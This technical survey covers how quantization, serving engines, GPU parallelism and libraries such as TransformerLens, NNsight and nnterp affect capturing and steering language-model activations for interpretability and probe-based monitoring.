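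**Steering vectors** carry over well to quantized models. In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) looked for the single direction that makes a chat model refuse harmful requests. They quantized Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B with LLM.int8() and with AWQ, which protects the weights that matter most for typical inputs. In all four quantized models, the best direction came from the same layer and token position as in the original. When they instead pruned the models by setting half the weights to zero, the position changed in four of five cases.

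Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, extracted steering vectors separately at 16 bits, INT8 and NF4 from four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The cosine similarity with the 16-bit vector was 0.989 to 0.998 for INT8 and 0.945 to 0.990 for NF4, with Llama-3.1-8B at the low end. At 0.945, the perpendicular component is about a third as long as the vector, so the directions differ noticeably. They also steered the models to the same change in sentiment and compared how much accuracy they lost on math problems. The loss for INT8 matched the 16-bit model's to within the 3-point margin they had set, while the result for NF4 was inconclusive. Quantization itself sometimes reduced accuracy more than steering did: NF4 lowered Mistral-7B's score on the math problems by 18 points before any steering.

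*One Vector or Many?* (Makarov, 2026) applied steering vectors and more elaborate steering maps from 16-bit models to quantized ones, to reduce toxic text in Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B. A researcher who already has a vector would want to reuse it this way, but Bhandari and Wade did not test this. Quantizing to NF4 shifted the models' average activations by 7% to 11%, yet transferring the ordinary steering vector to the NF4 model worked about as well as refitting it on that model. There was no significant difference, and the 95% intervals rule out extra toxicity of more than 14% of what remained after ordinary steering.

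**Probes** probably carry over too, but the evidence is less direct. *DECK* (2026) compared last-layer activations of Llama-3-8B in NF4 and 16 bits on identical text and found a mean cosine similarity of 0.98. Probes for whether the model's answer was correct gave the same result at both precisions, but the study fitted a separate probe for each. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) trained its probes on 4-bit models. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (Fu, Long and colleagues, 2025) reports that quantized models still represent whether a statement is true, even when a prompt makes them answer falsely.

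These results show that the information is still there, but not that an old probe's threshold still works. If quantization shifts a probe's scores by a roughly constant amount, the probe may still rank conversations correctly but raise far too many alarms or too few. A team that monitors a quantized model should at least recalibrate the threshold on that model. Changing between floating-point formats matters much less. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), the choice of format for training changed accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points.

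The results look worst for **sparse autoencoder features**. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few *features* from a large learned dictionary. Duan ran the same SAE on a model's activations before and after quantization. A feature "survived" if its values before and after, on the same tokens, had a correlation above 0.9. The table also gives the change in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

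| Bits per weight | Pythia-70M: features surviving | Perplexity | Gemma-2-2B: features surviving | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | +1.0% | 99.1% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86.3% | +2.3% | 81.3% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62.4% | +14.7% | 51.3% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 38.0% | +71.2% | 27.7% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 14.5% | +371.1% | 12.4% | +46.1% |

Duan's main point is that Gemma's prediction improved at 7 bits while nearly a fifth of its features degraded. This result deserves some caution because Gemma's perplexity before quantization was 459, or 46 with a longer context, which is very high for this model. The 4-bit results are also weak evidence about deployed 4-bit models, because Duan used plain rounding with one scale per output channel, and few people would deploy a model whose perplexity had risen by 46%. The 8-bit results are more relevant, and almost all features survive at that precision.

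The same Gemma model's steering vector survived NF4 quantization in Makarov's experiment, which seems to conflict with Duan's results. NF4's small blocks explain part of the difference. Averaging probably explains more, because a steering vector is a mean over many examples, which cancels much of the rounding noise, whereas Duan's test compares a feature's value token by token. Weak features were lost most often. At 6 bits, 92% of Gemma's features in the top quarter by peak activation survived, compared with 5% in the bottom quarter.

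Whether an SAE still works on a compressed model also depends on the measure of performance. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) found that SAEs trained on the original GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B did about as well on pruned versions as newly trained SAEs. They mainly measured how well each SAE performed as a whole, but an SAE can reconstruct activations well even if some of its features no longer fire on the same tokens.

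**Neuron-level findings** are mixed. Singh and Sajjad found almost no change in the share of neurons that stay near zero on every input. In Phi-2's first layer, that share was 21.5% at 4, 8 and 16 bits. The number of neurons that mattered strongly to the prediction changed more, falling from 1,487 to 1,113 in Mistral-7B at 4 bits and rising from 966 to 1,104 in Phi-2. Two models with equal counts could still rely on different neurons.

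*Through a Compressed Lens* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tracked individual neurons that help models recall facts. In Qwen2.5-7B, quantization reduced these neurons' contributions most in the last two layers. In Llama-3-8B, contributions fell in the middle-to-late layers and rose in the final layers. The study's summary describes the damage as mainly in the last layers, which fits the Qwen results better than the Llama results.

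Quantization can damage a model's attention heads without visibly changing its answers. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) studied heads that retrieve a name from earlier in the sentence. They rounded ten of these heads in Pythia-410M to 4 bits, using deliberately poor scales. The heads' direct contribution to the right answer fell by 1.70 logits, but the model's final preference for that answer fell by only 0.54 because other components made up the difference. Larger models compensated less. When the researchers switched off enough heads to remove 0.5 logits, Pythia-410M recovered all of it, while Pythia-12B lost about 0.38. The components of a circuit mapped at full precision may therefore contribute in different proportions after quantization, even if the model's answers look the same.

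The clearest numbers on how quantization affects attribution maps come from image classifiers. *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (2026) compared LIME explanations before and after quantization to INT4. LIME hides parts of the input and measures how the output changes. The correlation between the two sets of explanations was 0.984 for DenseNet-161 and 0.283 for MobileNet-V2. Because the effect varies so much between architectures, researchers can't assume that a language model's attributions will stay the same after quantization.

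### Loading quantized models in research tools

Hugging Face Transformers loads most quantized formats and keeps the usual module layout, so hooks on activations work. NNsight, a library for reading and editing the internals of PyTorch models, passes loading options on to Transformers, as does nnterp, which is built on NNsight. A researcher using these tools can usually capture and steer a 4-bit model's activations without extra code. The weights she reads are still packed bytes unless she first unpacks the model with the Transformers method `dequantize()`, which only some formats support.

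TransformerLens is more restrictive. Its older model class accepts 4-bit bitsandbytes models and rejects 8-bit ones. The newer TransformerBridge wraps the Hugging Face model itself, which should make quantized loading easier. But *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced the bridge in April before the developers had documented and tested the whole process, which they planned to do within about three months. The bridge's compatibility mode is a particular obstacle because it folds normalization weights into the matrices that follow, which isn't possible while those matrices are packed.

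Researchers often avoid the problem by simulating quantization. Duan rounded the weights, converted them back to floating point, and ran the model in TransformerLens, as did Gupta and colleagues. Every hook and gradient then works as usual. The simulation saves no memory, and it leaves out any rounding of activations or cached keys that the deployed model does.

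## Serving stacks: batching, caching and splitting a model across GPUs

Research code usually runs a fixed batch of prompts and returns tensors with separate dimensions for prompts and tokens. A serving engine runs whichever tokens its users need next and may split the computation across several GPUs. A hook that fires correctly inside an engine can therefore return a mixture of several users' tokens or only part of a sum, and may return nothing for most of a prompt.

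### Three requests in one engine

Early serving systems waited for every request in a batch to finish before admitting new ones. According to *GAUSS* (2026), a system called Orca introduced *continuous batching*, in which requests can join or leave after every step. Gordic, in *Inside vLLM*, explains that vLLM joins the tokens of all requests into one long "super sequence", and the attention kernel stops each request from attending to the others. The residual stream then has one row per token and no batch dimension.

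To keep a very long prompt from delaying other requests, engines limit the number of tokens per step and split long prompts into pieces, which is called *chunked prefill*. The scheduler first admits requests that are already generating, then fills the remaining space with prompt tokens. vLLM's *Optimization and Tuning* lists chunked prefill as on by default. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving* (2026) notes that in version 0.6.3 it applied only to context lengths above 32,768 tokens. Older capture code may therefore assume that a prompt arrives in one piece.

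Take a toy engine that processes at most eight tokens per step and caches tokens in blocks of four (vLLM's default is 16). Request A has a prompt of 3 tokens, B has 10 and C has 6. The first five tokens of C are the same as B's. A and B arrive first, and C arrives after step 1. The table gives token positions, counted from 0:

| Step | A | B | C | Rows a hook gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–2 (prompt) | 0–4 (prompt) | – | 8 |
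| 2 | 3 (answer) | 5–9 (prompt) | 4–5 (prompt) | 8 |
| 3 | 4 (answer) | 10 (answer) | 6 (answer) | 3 |

The engine skips C's first four tokens because B has already filled that block of the cache. C also shares its fifth token with B, but the engine computes that token again because, according to vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, it reuses only full blocks.

A simple hook on layer 20 saves three tensors with 8, 8 and 3 rows. The tensors don't mark where one request ends and the next begins. In step 1, a line such as `h[-1]`, meant to read the end of a prompt, returns the activation for B's token 4, which is only halfway through B's prompt.

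To label the rows, the hook needs two facts about each request from the scheduler: its first row in this step, and how many of its tokens are already in the KV cache. For step 2:

```python
ids    = ["A", "B", "C"]
starts = [0, 1, 6, 8]      # first row of each request, then the row count
cached = [3, 5, 4]         # tokens of each request already in the KV cache

for r, done, lo, hi in zip(ids, cached, starts, starts[1:]):
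    for row in range(lo, hi):
        saved[r, done + row - lo] = resid[row].clone()
```

Row 7, for example, belongs to C and has position 4 + 7 − 6 = 5. The labels have to come from the same step as the tensor, because the number of requests, the number of tokens and the assignment of tokens to rows can all change between steps (*CoRun*, 2026).

Some operators run prefill and decode on separate groups of GPUs. The prefill GPUs pass on the KV cache but not the residual stream, so a hook on the decode GPUs can't record the prompt's residual stream. A researcher who wants the residual stream for both the prompt and the generated tokens has to capture it on both groups and match the records by request.

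### Tokens that come from the cache

The hook records no rows for C's tokens 0 to 3. After a cache hit, only the uncached tokens go through the projections, attention and MLPs, as *Adaptive Context Parallelism for Production LLM Serving* (2026) describes. The engine does not compute the cached tokens' residual streams, head outputs or neuron activations for this request.

In a chat, the system prompt and all earlier turns are often cached, so the engine may process only the newest message. A probe meant to average over the whole conversation would then average over only that message.

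There are several ways around this:

- **Turn the cache off.** Setting `enable_prefix_caching=False` makes the engine compute every prompt in full, which slows down all users. vLLM does something similar for single requests. When a user asks for the probabilities of the prompt's tokens, vLLM ignores the prefix cache and recomputes the whole prompt, because it doesn't store those probabilities.
- **Give the request its own salt.** A request can include a `cache_salt`, a value that becomes part of the cache's lookup key. vLLM added it so that customers can't detect each other's cached prompts by timing the responses. A request with a new salt matches nothing in the cache, so the engine computes its whole prompt while other requests keep the benefit of caching.
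- **Save the activations the first time.** A token's activations depend only on the tokens up to and including it, so they remain valid for any later request with the same beginning. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, describes a built-in feature that keeps them in the same kind of blocks as the keys and values.

The salt is probably best for occasional captures. Saving activations makes more sense for a monitor that runs on every request, although the saved activations take up memory that could otherwise hold more of the KV cache.

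Steering a model with prefix caching turned on can affect other users. vLLM identifies a cached block by its tokens, the blocks before it and a few extras such as a salt, but not by the steering vector. Suppose a researcher steers every token of a prompt after layer 20. The keys and values that layers 21 to 36 write to the cache reflect the steering, and the next request with the same system prompt will reuse them. Conversely, a steered request can reuse ordinary blocks from the cache, which leaves its prompt unsteered. Using a separate salt for each steering setting prevents both problems.

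### Draft tokens and interrupted requests

*Speculative decoding* lets an engine generate several tokens per step. A small draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one forward pass. The engine accepts proposals from left to right until the first rejection, then replaces the rejected token with one sampled from the large model's corrected probabilities.

Suppose A's latest token is at position 10 and the draft model proposes tokens for positions 11, 12 and 13. The large model processes four rows, one for each position from 10 to 13. If the engine accepts token 11 and rejects token 12, the last two rows belong to text that never appears in the answer. The replacement for token 12 goes through the model in the next step. A hook that appends rows to a list keeps both versions of position 12. The dictionary in the code above overwrites the rejected row for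 position 12, but if the answer ends there, the rejected row for position 13 stays in the record.

When a hook at layer 20 runs, the engine hasn't yet decided which rows to discard, because it does that only after the final layer. A monitor should therefore wait for the decision. Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026), in *Speculative Probing*, built one that reads only accepted tokens. Their monitor reuses the draft module that ships with models such as Qwen3.5, a single transformer layer that takes the large model's final hidden states as input. This module has already cached keys and values for the whole text. The monitor appends a learned vector that attends to them and classifies the result. It correctly sorted all 100 test documents by whether they contained personal information, while a probe on the average of the last-layer hidden states got 72% right. Another probe that read a middle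 layer at every token also scored 100%, so the monitor's advantage over that probe is lower overhead. Prefix caching should also interfere less with the monitor, because it works from cached keys and values.

Engines may also run the same tokens twice. When the KV cache is full, the engine interrupts some requests and frees their memory, which is called *preemption*. According to *Simulate Before You Scale* (2026), the engine must recompute or reload an interrupted request's keys and values before the request can continue. vLLM recomputes them by default. A hook then runs again on the prompt and on the part of the answer already generated, which the engine now processes as prefill.

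A running average will count these tokens twice unless the monitor checks positions. The two copies can also differ slightly, because kernels may round differently when the batch has a different shape. The first copy produced the tokens the user has already received, but the rest of the answer attends to keys and values from the second. Overwriting helps with rejected drafts, but here it discards the first copy. A researcher who needs an exact record should drop rejected rows explicitly and store the step number with each remaining row.

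### What each GPU holds

Operators split a model across GPUs when it is too large for one or when they want more memory for the KV cache. vLLM's documentation describes three ways of splitting the model itself. The examples use Qwen3-8B on two GPUs for the first two and Qwen3-30B-A3B on eight GPUs for the third.

| Method | What each GPU holds | What a hook on one GPU can read |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of every layer: 16 query heads, 4 key-value heads and 6,144 neurons | Its own heads and neurons, and the whole residual stream |
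| Pipeline parallelism | Some layers in full, such as layers 1 to 18 | Everything in those layers and nothing from the others |
| Expert parallelism | Some experts in full: 16 of the 128 in each layer | The tokens that the router sent to those experts |

**Pipeline parallelism** is the easiest to work with because every value in a layer is complete on one GPU. But in vLLM, each process has placeholder modules for the layers it doesn't hold. If layer 30 is on another GPU, a researcher can attach a hook to its placeholder on the first GPU without getting an error, but the hook will never fire.

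**Expert parallelism** spreads each token's internals across GPUs. Qwen3-30B-A3B routes each token to eight experts, which may sit on eight different GPUs, so a researcher who wants to separate their contributions needs records from all of those GPUs, plus the routing choices. vLLM can also move experts between GPUs to balance the load, so the researcher can't assume that an expert stays on the same GPU.

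**Tensor parallelism** changes what individual values mean. Each GPU computes its own share of an MLP's neurons from the full input. The down projection needs all the neurons, so each GPU multiplies the ones it has by the matching rows of the matrix. With four neurons and an output of two numbers, the calculation looks like this:

$$
\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1 & 2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{GPU 0: }(1,\;2)}
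\;+\;
\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}3 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2 & 1\\ 1 & -1\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{GPU 1: }(7,\;2)}
\;=\;(8,\;4).
$$

The GPUs then add their results in an operation called an *all-reduce*, after which both hold the full output, (8, 4). A hook that reads the value on GPU 0 before the all-reduce gets (1, 2), which has the right shape but is only part of the output. A hook that runs on both GPUs after the all-reduce saves the same value twice.

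The attention block ends the same way, with each GPU multiplying its own heads by their rows of $W_O$. The results are summed across GPUs, and every GPU adds the full sum to its own copy of the residual stream. The residual stream is therefore the easiest thing to capture, because a researcher can read all of it from one GPU.

Researchers have to combine other values from all the GPUs, and the method depends on the hook point. They concatenate head outputs and neurons, but add partial block outputs. Packed projections are easy to combine incorrectly. Each GPU's packed MLP output contains its gate values followed by its up values, so concatenating the outputs of two GPUs gives gate, up, gate, up. The researcher has to separate each GPU's gate and up values before joining them across GPUs.

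Steering has the reverse problem. If a hook adds a vector to the partial outputs on both GPUs, the all-reduce doubles it, so only one GPU should add it there. After the all-reduce, both GPUs must add it. If only one does, their copies of the residual stream differ, only half the heads and neurons respond to the steering, and the engine raises no error.

Every GPU usually has the whole residual stream, but some engines split the tokens of a long prompt among GPUs (context parallelism) or divide the normalization work by token between all-reduces (sequence parallelism). Each GPU then has complete vectors for only some of the tokens.

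In DMI-Lib, Yu and colleagues give each GPU its own ring buffer and tag every record with that GPU's place in the split. The GPUs exchange no extra data during the run, and whoever analyses the records joins them afterwards by tag, request and token.

In *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026) put capture code inside DeepSpeed, a library that supports tensor parallelism. At each decode step, they saved only the newest token's vectors. Once the answer was complete, they multiplied these vectors by the unembedding matrix to get each layer's top prediction for the next token, a method called the logit lens. For Llama-3.1-70B and 1,500 tokens, the vectors from all 80 layers take up 1.97 GB for each type of activation. Saving a logit for each of the 128,256 vocabulary entries instead would take almost 16 times as much space. With Llama-3.1-8B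 on four GPUs, their system processed 25 tokens per second, compared with 0.6 for a version that reran the model for every layer. Most of that gain probably comes from avoiding the repeated runs.

### Why serving engines offer no gradients

Computing a gradient requires a record of the forward pass. PyTorch normally keeps one, but engines such as vLLM run the model in *inference mode*, which turns this off. (Calling `model.eval()` does not. It only changes how layers such as dropout behave.)

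Turning the record back on would not be enough to compute gradients, because the backward pass also needs many of the intermediate values, and engines reuse that memory almost immediately. In Qwen3-8B, the gate and up values of all the MLPs take 1.8 MB per token, 12 times as much as the KV cache. Many serving kernels also have no backward version. During decode, a new token attends to keys and values that the engine computed in earlier steps. Even a complete record of the current step would not include those computations, so no gradient could reach the prompt's embeddings.

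The usual solution is to save the token IDs and run the finished text through ordinary PyTorch code. One forward pass covers the prompt and the whole answer. If the weights stay fixed, the backward pass takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass.

Training code does compute gradients, but it saves memory in two ways that affect researchers.

**Activation recomputation**, also called gradient checkpointing, keeps each layer's input and discards most of the values computed inside the layer. When the backward pass reaches that layer, PyTorch runs it again. Hooks inside the layer therefore usually fire twice, and the second round goes through the layers in reverse order, so a hook that appends to a list collects duplicates. A hook on the layer's final output may fire only once, because PyTorch can stop the rerun once it has recomputed the values needed for the backward pass. An intervention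 has to make the same change in both runs. If a hook steers only the first, the gradients mix steered and unsteered values. PyTorch's default check doesn't detect this error because it compares only the shapes and number formats of the two runs.

**Sharded parameters** affect weights more than activations. With PyTorch's FSDP or DeepSpeed's ZeRO-3, each GPU permanently stores only a slice of every weight matrix. The GPUs assemble a layer's full weights just before it runs and free them afterwards. Each GPU processes its own examples, so its activations are complete, unlike the head outputs under tensor parallelism. But a script that reads `o_proj.weight` between steps doesn't get the full matrix. On eight GPUs, the current version of FSDP gives each GPU 512 of the matrix's 4,096 rows, while ZeRO-3 returns an empty tensor. All the GPUs have to take part in assembling the full matrix, so the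 program hangs if the script requests it on only one.

Gradients with respect to the weights are harder to recover. Training code sums them over the examples in a batch and leaves each GPU with a slice of the total. A researcher who wants to know how one training example changed the model has to run that example separately.

### Goodfire's harvest from Kimi K2 Thinking

Goodfire, an interpretability company, wanted to train a sparse autoencoder on Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how its engineers collected the training data, the residual stream at one layer for 3 billion tokens. At 100 tokens per second, collecting it would have taken 347 days.

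The engineers added capture to their own copy of SGLang and made two decisions that avoided much of the work described above. First, they ran only prefill, because they already had the text, including the model's answers. They also chose not to support CUDA graphs, which mainly speed up decode. Second, they captured the residual stream just after the layer adds the MLP's output. By then the eight GPUs have combined their partial results, so the capture code did not have to join them.

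They still had to move the data off the GPU without stalling the model. Like DMI-Lib, their engine copies each captured tensor to a reserved area of GPU memory, then a separate CPU thread moves it off the GPU while the model keeps running. Another thread separates the data by request, works out each token's position across chunks, compresses the data and writes it to disk. Labeling the data correctly took care because some of SGLang's fields, such as `seq_lens`, mean different things in prefill and decode.

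With capture running, each eight-GPU machine processed 14,000 tokens per second. Ten machines could finish the job in about six hours, and Goodfire estimates that a simpler approach on the same hardware would have taken close to a week. Goodfire gives no speed with capture turned off, so it is unclear how much capture slows the engine.

The result took up about 33 TB. Kimi K2's residual stream has 7,168 numbers per token, so the uncompressed data would have taken up 43 TB in bfloat16, and compression removed only about a quarter. Saving all 61 layers at the same rate would have taken about 2,000 TB. After training the autoencoder, Goodfire used its features to steer the model's chain of thought as the model generated it.

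### How much data leaves the GPU

Even a modest capture produces far more data than the text it comes from. Schmitt-Ulms gives the example of four layers of Qwen3-8B in a 16-bit format. For 8,192 tokens, this comes to

$$
4 \times 8{,}192 \times 4{,}096 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 268 \text{ MB}.
$$

The text itself would take about 30 to 40 KB. Schmitt-Ulms therefore considers it impractical to return hidden states in the engine's ordinary response, and vLLM's built-in extraction writes them to a file instead.

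A busy server produces this data continuously. Suppose one GPU processes 25,000 prompt tokens per second with Qwen3-8B. The last row of the table uses a ratio for Qwen3-4B from ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States*, a comparison by DMI-Lib's developers. Capturing queries, keys, values, head outputs, MLP values and several other internals produced about 13 times as much data as capturing hidden states alone.

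| What leaves the GPU | Per token | Per second | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One probe score | 4 bytes | 0.1 MB | 9 GB |
| Residual stream, one layer | 8 KB | 205 MB | 18 TB |
| Residual stream, input and all 36 layers | 303 KB | 7.6 GB | 655 TB |
| Most internals except attention patterns | about 3.9 MB | about 98 GB | about 8,500 TB |

A PCIe 5.0 connection between a GPU and its CPU carries at most about 64 GB per second in each direction. The rate in the last row exceeds that. The connection can carry the full residual stream, but few operators could afford to store it for long.

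A monitor can avoid most of this traffic by running its probe on the GPU. A linear probe needs only 4,096 multiplications per token, and sending its score instead of the activation reduces the data by a factor of about 2,000. But the operator has to choose the probe in advance and can't apply a new one later to unsaved activations.

When researchers need the activations, they can capture fewer layers or fewer requests. By default, DMI-Lib captures everything and lets the model slow down when the capture buffer fills. It can instead skip capturing some requests, either by a rule the user sets or starting with the newest, because older requests are more likely to finish soon and leave a complete record. Skipping protects users from delays, but it leaves the most gaps when traffic is heaviest, which may make it unsuitable for safety monitoring.

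## Tools that instrument research code

Researchers who don't need live traffic can avoid most of a serving engine's complications by running the model themselves in ordinary PyTorch or JAX code. Under eager execution, every module hook fires. The remaining problems come from code layout, such as values that no module returns and names that differ between model families. Several libraries deal with these problems, some by running a copy of the model written for research and others by instrumenting the developer's own code.

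A small activation-patching task makes the differences concrete. A researcher runs Qwen3-8B on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and saves the last token's residual stream after layer 20. She then runs "The Colosseum is in the city of", puts the saved vector in the same place, and checks whether the model predicts Paris instead of Rome. Here is the task with plain PyTorch hooks, where `paris` and `rome` are the two tokenized prompts:

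```python
layer, saved = model.model.layers[19], {}     # Python counts from 0

def read(module, args, output):
    saved["h"] = output[:, -1].clone()

def write(module, args, output):
    output = output.clone()
    output[:, -1] = saved["h"]
    return output

with torch.no_grad():
    handle = layer.register_forward_hook(read)
    model(**paris)
    handle.remove()
    handle = layer.register_forward_hook(write)
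    logits = model(**rome).logits
    handle.remove()
```

This is often enough for a one-off experiment on a single model, but the bookkeeping is easy to get wrong. If she forgets the first `handle.remove()`, the `read` hook also runs on the second prompt and overwrites the saved vector with the Colosseum's. The patch then changes nothing, and she will probably conclude that layer 20 doesn't matter.

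### TransformerLens, from a rewritten model to a wrapped one

Versions 1 and 2 of TransformerLens loaded the published weights into the library's own transformer instead of running Hugging Face's code. This transformer had hook points between its operations as well as at the edges of its blocks. A script written for GPT-2 therefore worked on Llama, and researchers could access attention scores by name, like other internals. The strongest argument for rewriting a model is still that its layout can be designed for inspection and a refactoring at Hugging Face can't change what its hooks receive.

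The drawback was that somebody had to fit each new architecture into the shared implementation. Larson, the library's main maintainer since February 2026, describes any divergence from the Hugging Face version as a latent source of bugs. By version 2.0 the library covered about two dozen model families, and people kept requesting others.

TransformerBridge, the centerpiece of version 3, keeps the Hugging Face model and adds an *adapter*. The adapter maps one architecture's modules onto a few standard components (embedding, attention, MLP, normalization, block), and the library puts hook points with the same names on all of them. Following the calls in TransformerLens' migration guide, the task becomes:

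```python
bridge = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers(
    "Qwen/Qwen3-8B", device="cuda", dtype=torch.bfloat16)
name = "blocks.19.hook_out"
_, cache = bridge.run_with_cache("The Eiffel Tower is in the city of")

def write(h, hook):
    h[:, -1] = cache[name][:, -1]
    return h

logits = bridge.run_with_hooks("The Colosseum is in the city of",
                               fwd_hooks=[(name, write)])
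```

The library removes the hooks itself. The same script runs on any supported model once the researcher changes the model name and layer number. Version 3.0 shipped with support for 48 architectures. The bridge is a good default for anyone who wants to repeat one experiment across many model families.

A test suite compares each adapter's output with the Hugging Face model's. This catches adapters that change the computation, but not hook points that read the wrong tensor, because reading a tensor doesn't change the output. The bridge launched without the old options for splitting a model across several GPUs, and Larson put support for that on the roadmap.

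Old experiments can run on the bridge without errors but give different numbers. The older class, HookedTransformer, rewrote a model's weights on loading to simplify the mathematics without changing the predictions. In GPT-2, for example, it removed the mean from everything a block adds to the residual stream, so an output of (3, 1, 2) became (1, −1, 0). GPT-2's normalization would have subtracted the mean anyway. The bridge uses the raw values by default, so a probe or steering vector fitted to the processed values may not suit it. Calling `enable_compatibility_mode()` restores the old processing.

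Researchers with older code that uses HookedTransformer will eventually have to move away from it. TransformerLens' *Model Tables* page marks HookedTransformer as deprecated and schedules its removal for the next major version.

### NNsight: code that waits for the model

NNsight also runs the original model, but its users write no hook functions. With the interface in version 0.8.4, which NNsight's developers released on November 23, 2026, the task takes three statements inside two blocks:

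```python
model = TransformersModel("Qwen/Qwen3-8B", dispatch=True)
layer = model.model.layers[19]

with model.trace("The Eiffel Tower is in the city of"):
    h = layer.output[:, -1].save()

with model.trace("The Colosseum is in the city of"):
    layer.output[:, -1] = h
    logits = model.output.logits.save()
```

These lines look as if `layer.output` already existed. NNsight's guide for AI coding agents explains how this works:

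1. When Python reaches the `with` block, NNsight skips it, extracts its source code and compiles that into a function.
2. The function runs in a separate thread while the model runs in the main one.
3. When the function asks for `layer.output`, its thread waits. Once the model reaches that layer, an ordinary PyTorch hook supplies the tensor.
4. The model pauses until the function asks for another value or finishes, then continues with whatever the function assigned.

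A researcher can therefore use normal `if` statements and print real values. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes the original design, in which the library recorded the user's operations as an *intervention graph*, merged it with the model's own graph and ran it later.

Because the code waits for each value, it has to request values within a block in the order the model computes them. Requesting layer 20 and then layer 5 fails because layer 5 has already run. To run both prompts as a single batch, the researcher gives each prompt its own sub-block. Since both sub-blocks access layer 20, the researcher also has to add a *barrier* that makes the second wait until the first has read its vector. Without the barrier, Python raises an error saying that `h` is undefined.

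Researchers read gradients in a similar way. They open a `with loss.backward():` block and read `.grad` from tensors they obtained earlier, but from the last layer to the first.

NNsight's main advantage over module hooks is `.source`, which rewrites a module's `forward()` so that the calls inside it become readable. Qwen3's rotated queries and keys, which no module returns, are arguments to one of those calls:

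```python
with model.trace("The Eiffel Tower is in the city of"):
    args, kwargs = layer.self_attn.source.attention_interface_0.inputs
    q, k = args[1].save(), args[2].save()      # normalized and rotated
```

The researcher can also follow a call into the function it runs, down to PyTorch's fused attention operation. She can't go further, because `.source` rewrites Python and the fused operation runs as a GPU kernel. To read attention patterns, she still has to load the model with the basic attention implementation.

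### Sending the experiment to the model

NDIF, a research service built partly by NNsight's developers, runs NNsight code on models it already has in memory. For the example task, the researcher wraps both traces in `with model.session(remote=True):`. Her own machine loads the model's structure but not its weights. The session sends both traces as one request, so they wait in the queue only once. `h` stays on the server, and only the values she marks with `.save()` come back. Several users can share one running copy of a model, so nobody has to spend GPU time loading it for a short experiment.

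Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, who wanted to make large models easier to study, surveyed 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets 25%. Much better open models were available by then, and they suggest that engineering barriers partly explain why many researchers didn't use them. The survey can't separate these barriers from other reasons for choosing a small model, such as cost or comparability with earlier work.

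NDIF is most useful to researchers who have no GPUs and want to study a large open model. It can run only the models it hosts, so it does not give access to a company's private weights.

### When the model's authors change their code

Suppose Qwen3's maintainers rename `layers` to `blocks`, or make each layer return a tuple whose first element is the residual stream. The scripts above would fare differently:

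| | `layers` becomes `blocks` | A layer returns a tuple |
|---|---|---|
| Plain hooks | Error when looking up the layer. The researcher corrects the path. | Error at `output[:, -1]`. She adds `[0]` and rebuilds the tuple when writing. |
| TransformerBridge | The adapter no longer matches, and somebody has to update it. Her script stays the same. | The library has to pick out the right element. Her script stays the same. |
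| NNsight | Error when looking up the layer. She corrects the path or adds an alias with `rename`. | Error at `layer.output[:, -1]`. She adds `[0]`. |

These failures are at least visible. The opposite change, from a tuple to a tensor, caused silent bugs after Transformers 4.54, and NNsight doesn't prevent them because it passes on whatever the module returns. For example, an April 2026 copy of its guide zeroes a GPT-2 layer's output with `output[0][:] = 0`, but the notes for version 0.8.4 describe that output as a plain tensor. On a plain tensor, that line zeroes only the first prompt in the batch. The guide's patching example, which indexes `output[0][:, -1, :]`, would fail with an error instead.

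nnterp puts a layer of standard names on top of NNsight to absorb such changes. `model.layers_output[19]` returns the residual stream in GPT-2, Llama or Qwen3, whether the layer produced a tuple or a tensor, and assigning to it works too. If an unfamiliar model uses other names, the researcher supplies a short list of them. When the model loads, nnterp checks the shapes of module outputs and whether interventions change the prediction. It also tests that skipping layers has the expected effect and, if the researcher asked for attention patterns, that the weights sum to 1. Dumas calls these sanity checks and not guarantees, but they are more relevant to hooks than a comparison of final outputs. They make nnterp the safest of these options for a script that has to survive updates.

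Standard names help less with values computed inside a module. nnterp finds attention patterns through `.source`, so renaming a variable in Hugging Face's attention code can break access to them. In Dumas's 2025 list, access to attention patterns was still incomplete for four model classes, including gpt-oss.

### Values with more than one reader

Replacing a value between modules can be harder than reading it. In a Qwen3 layer, the code uses the residual stream after attention twice:

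```python
h = residual + attn_out
out = h + self.mlp(self.post_attention_layernorm(h))
```

A pre-hook on the normalization module can read `h`, but a new tensor returned by the hook replaces `h` only on the path through the normalization and the MLP. The final addition still uses the old `h`, so the researcher has patched only one of the two uses she meant to patch. Editing the tensor in place changes both, because they share the same memory.

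The PyTorch library graphpatch avoids the problem by automatically extracting a graph of the model's operations and working on that graph. The first addition is one node in the graph, and replacing its result changes it for every later operation. A researcher can patch the product inside an MLP in the same way, even if `down_proj` isn't a module. This approach suits causal experiments on values that module hooks can't replace cleanly. However, the extraction can run into the same obstacles as `torch.compile` when a model contains Python code that can't be represented in a graph.

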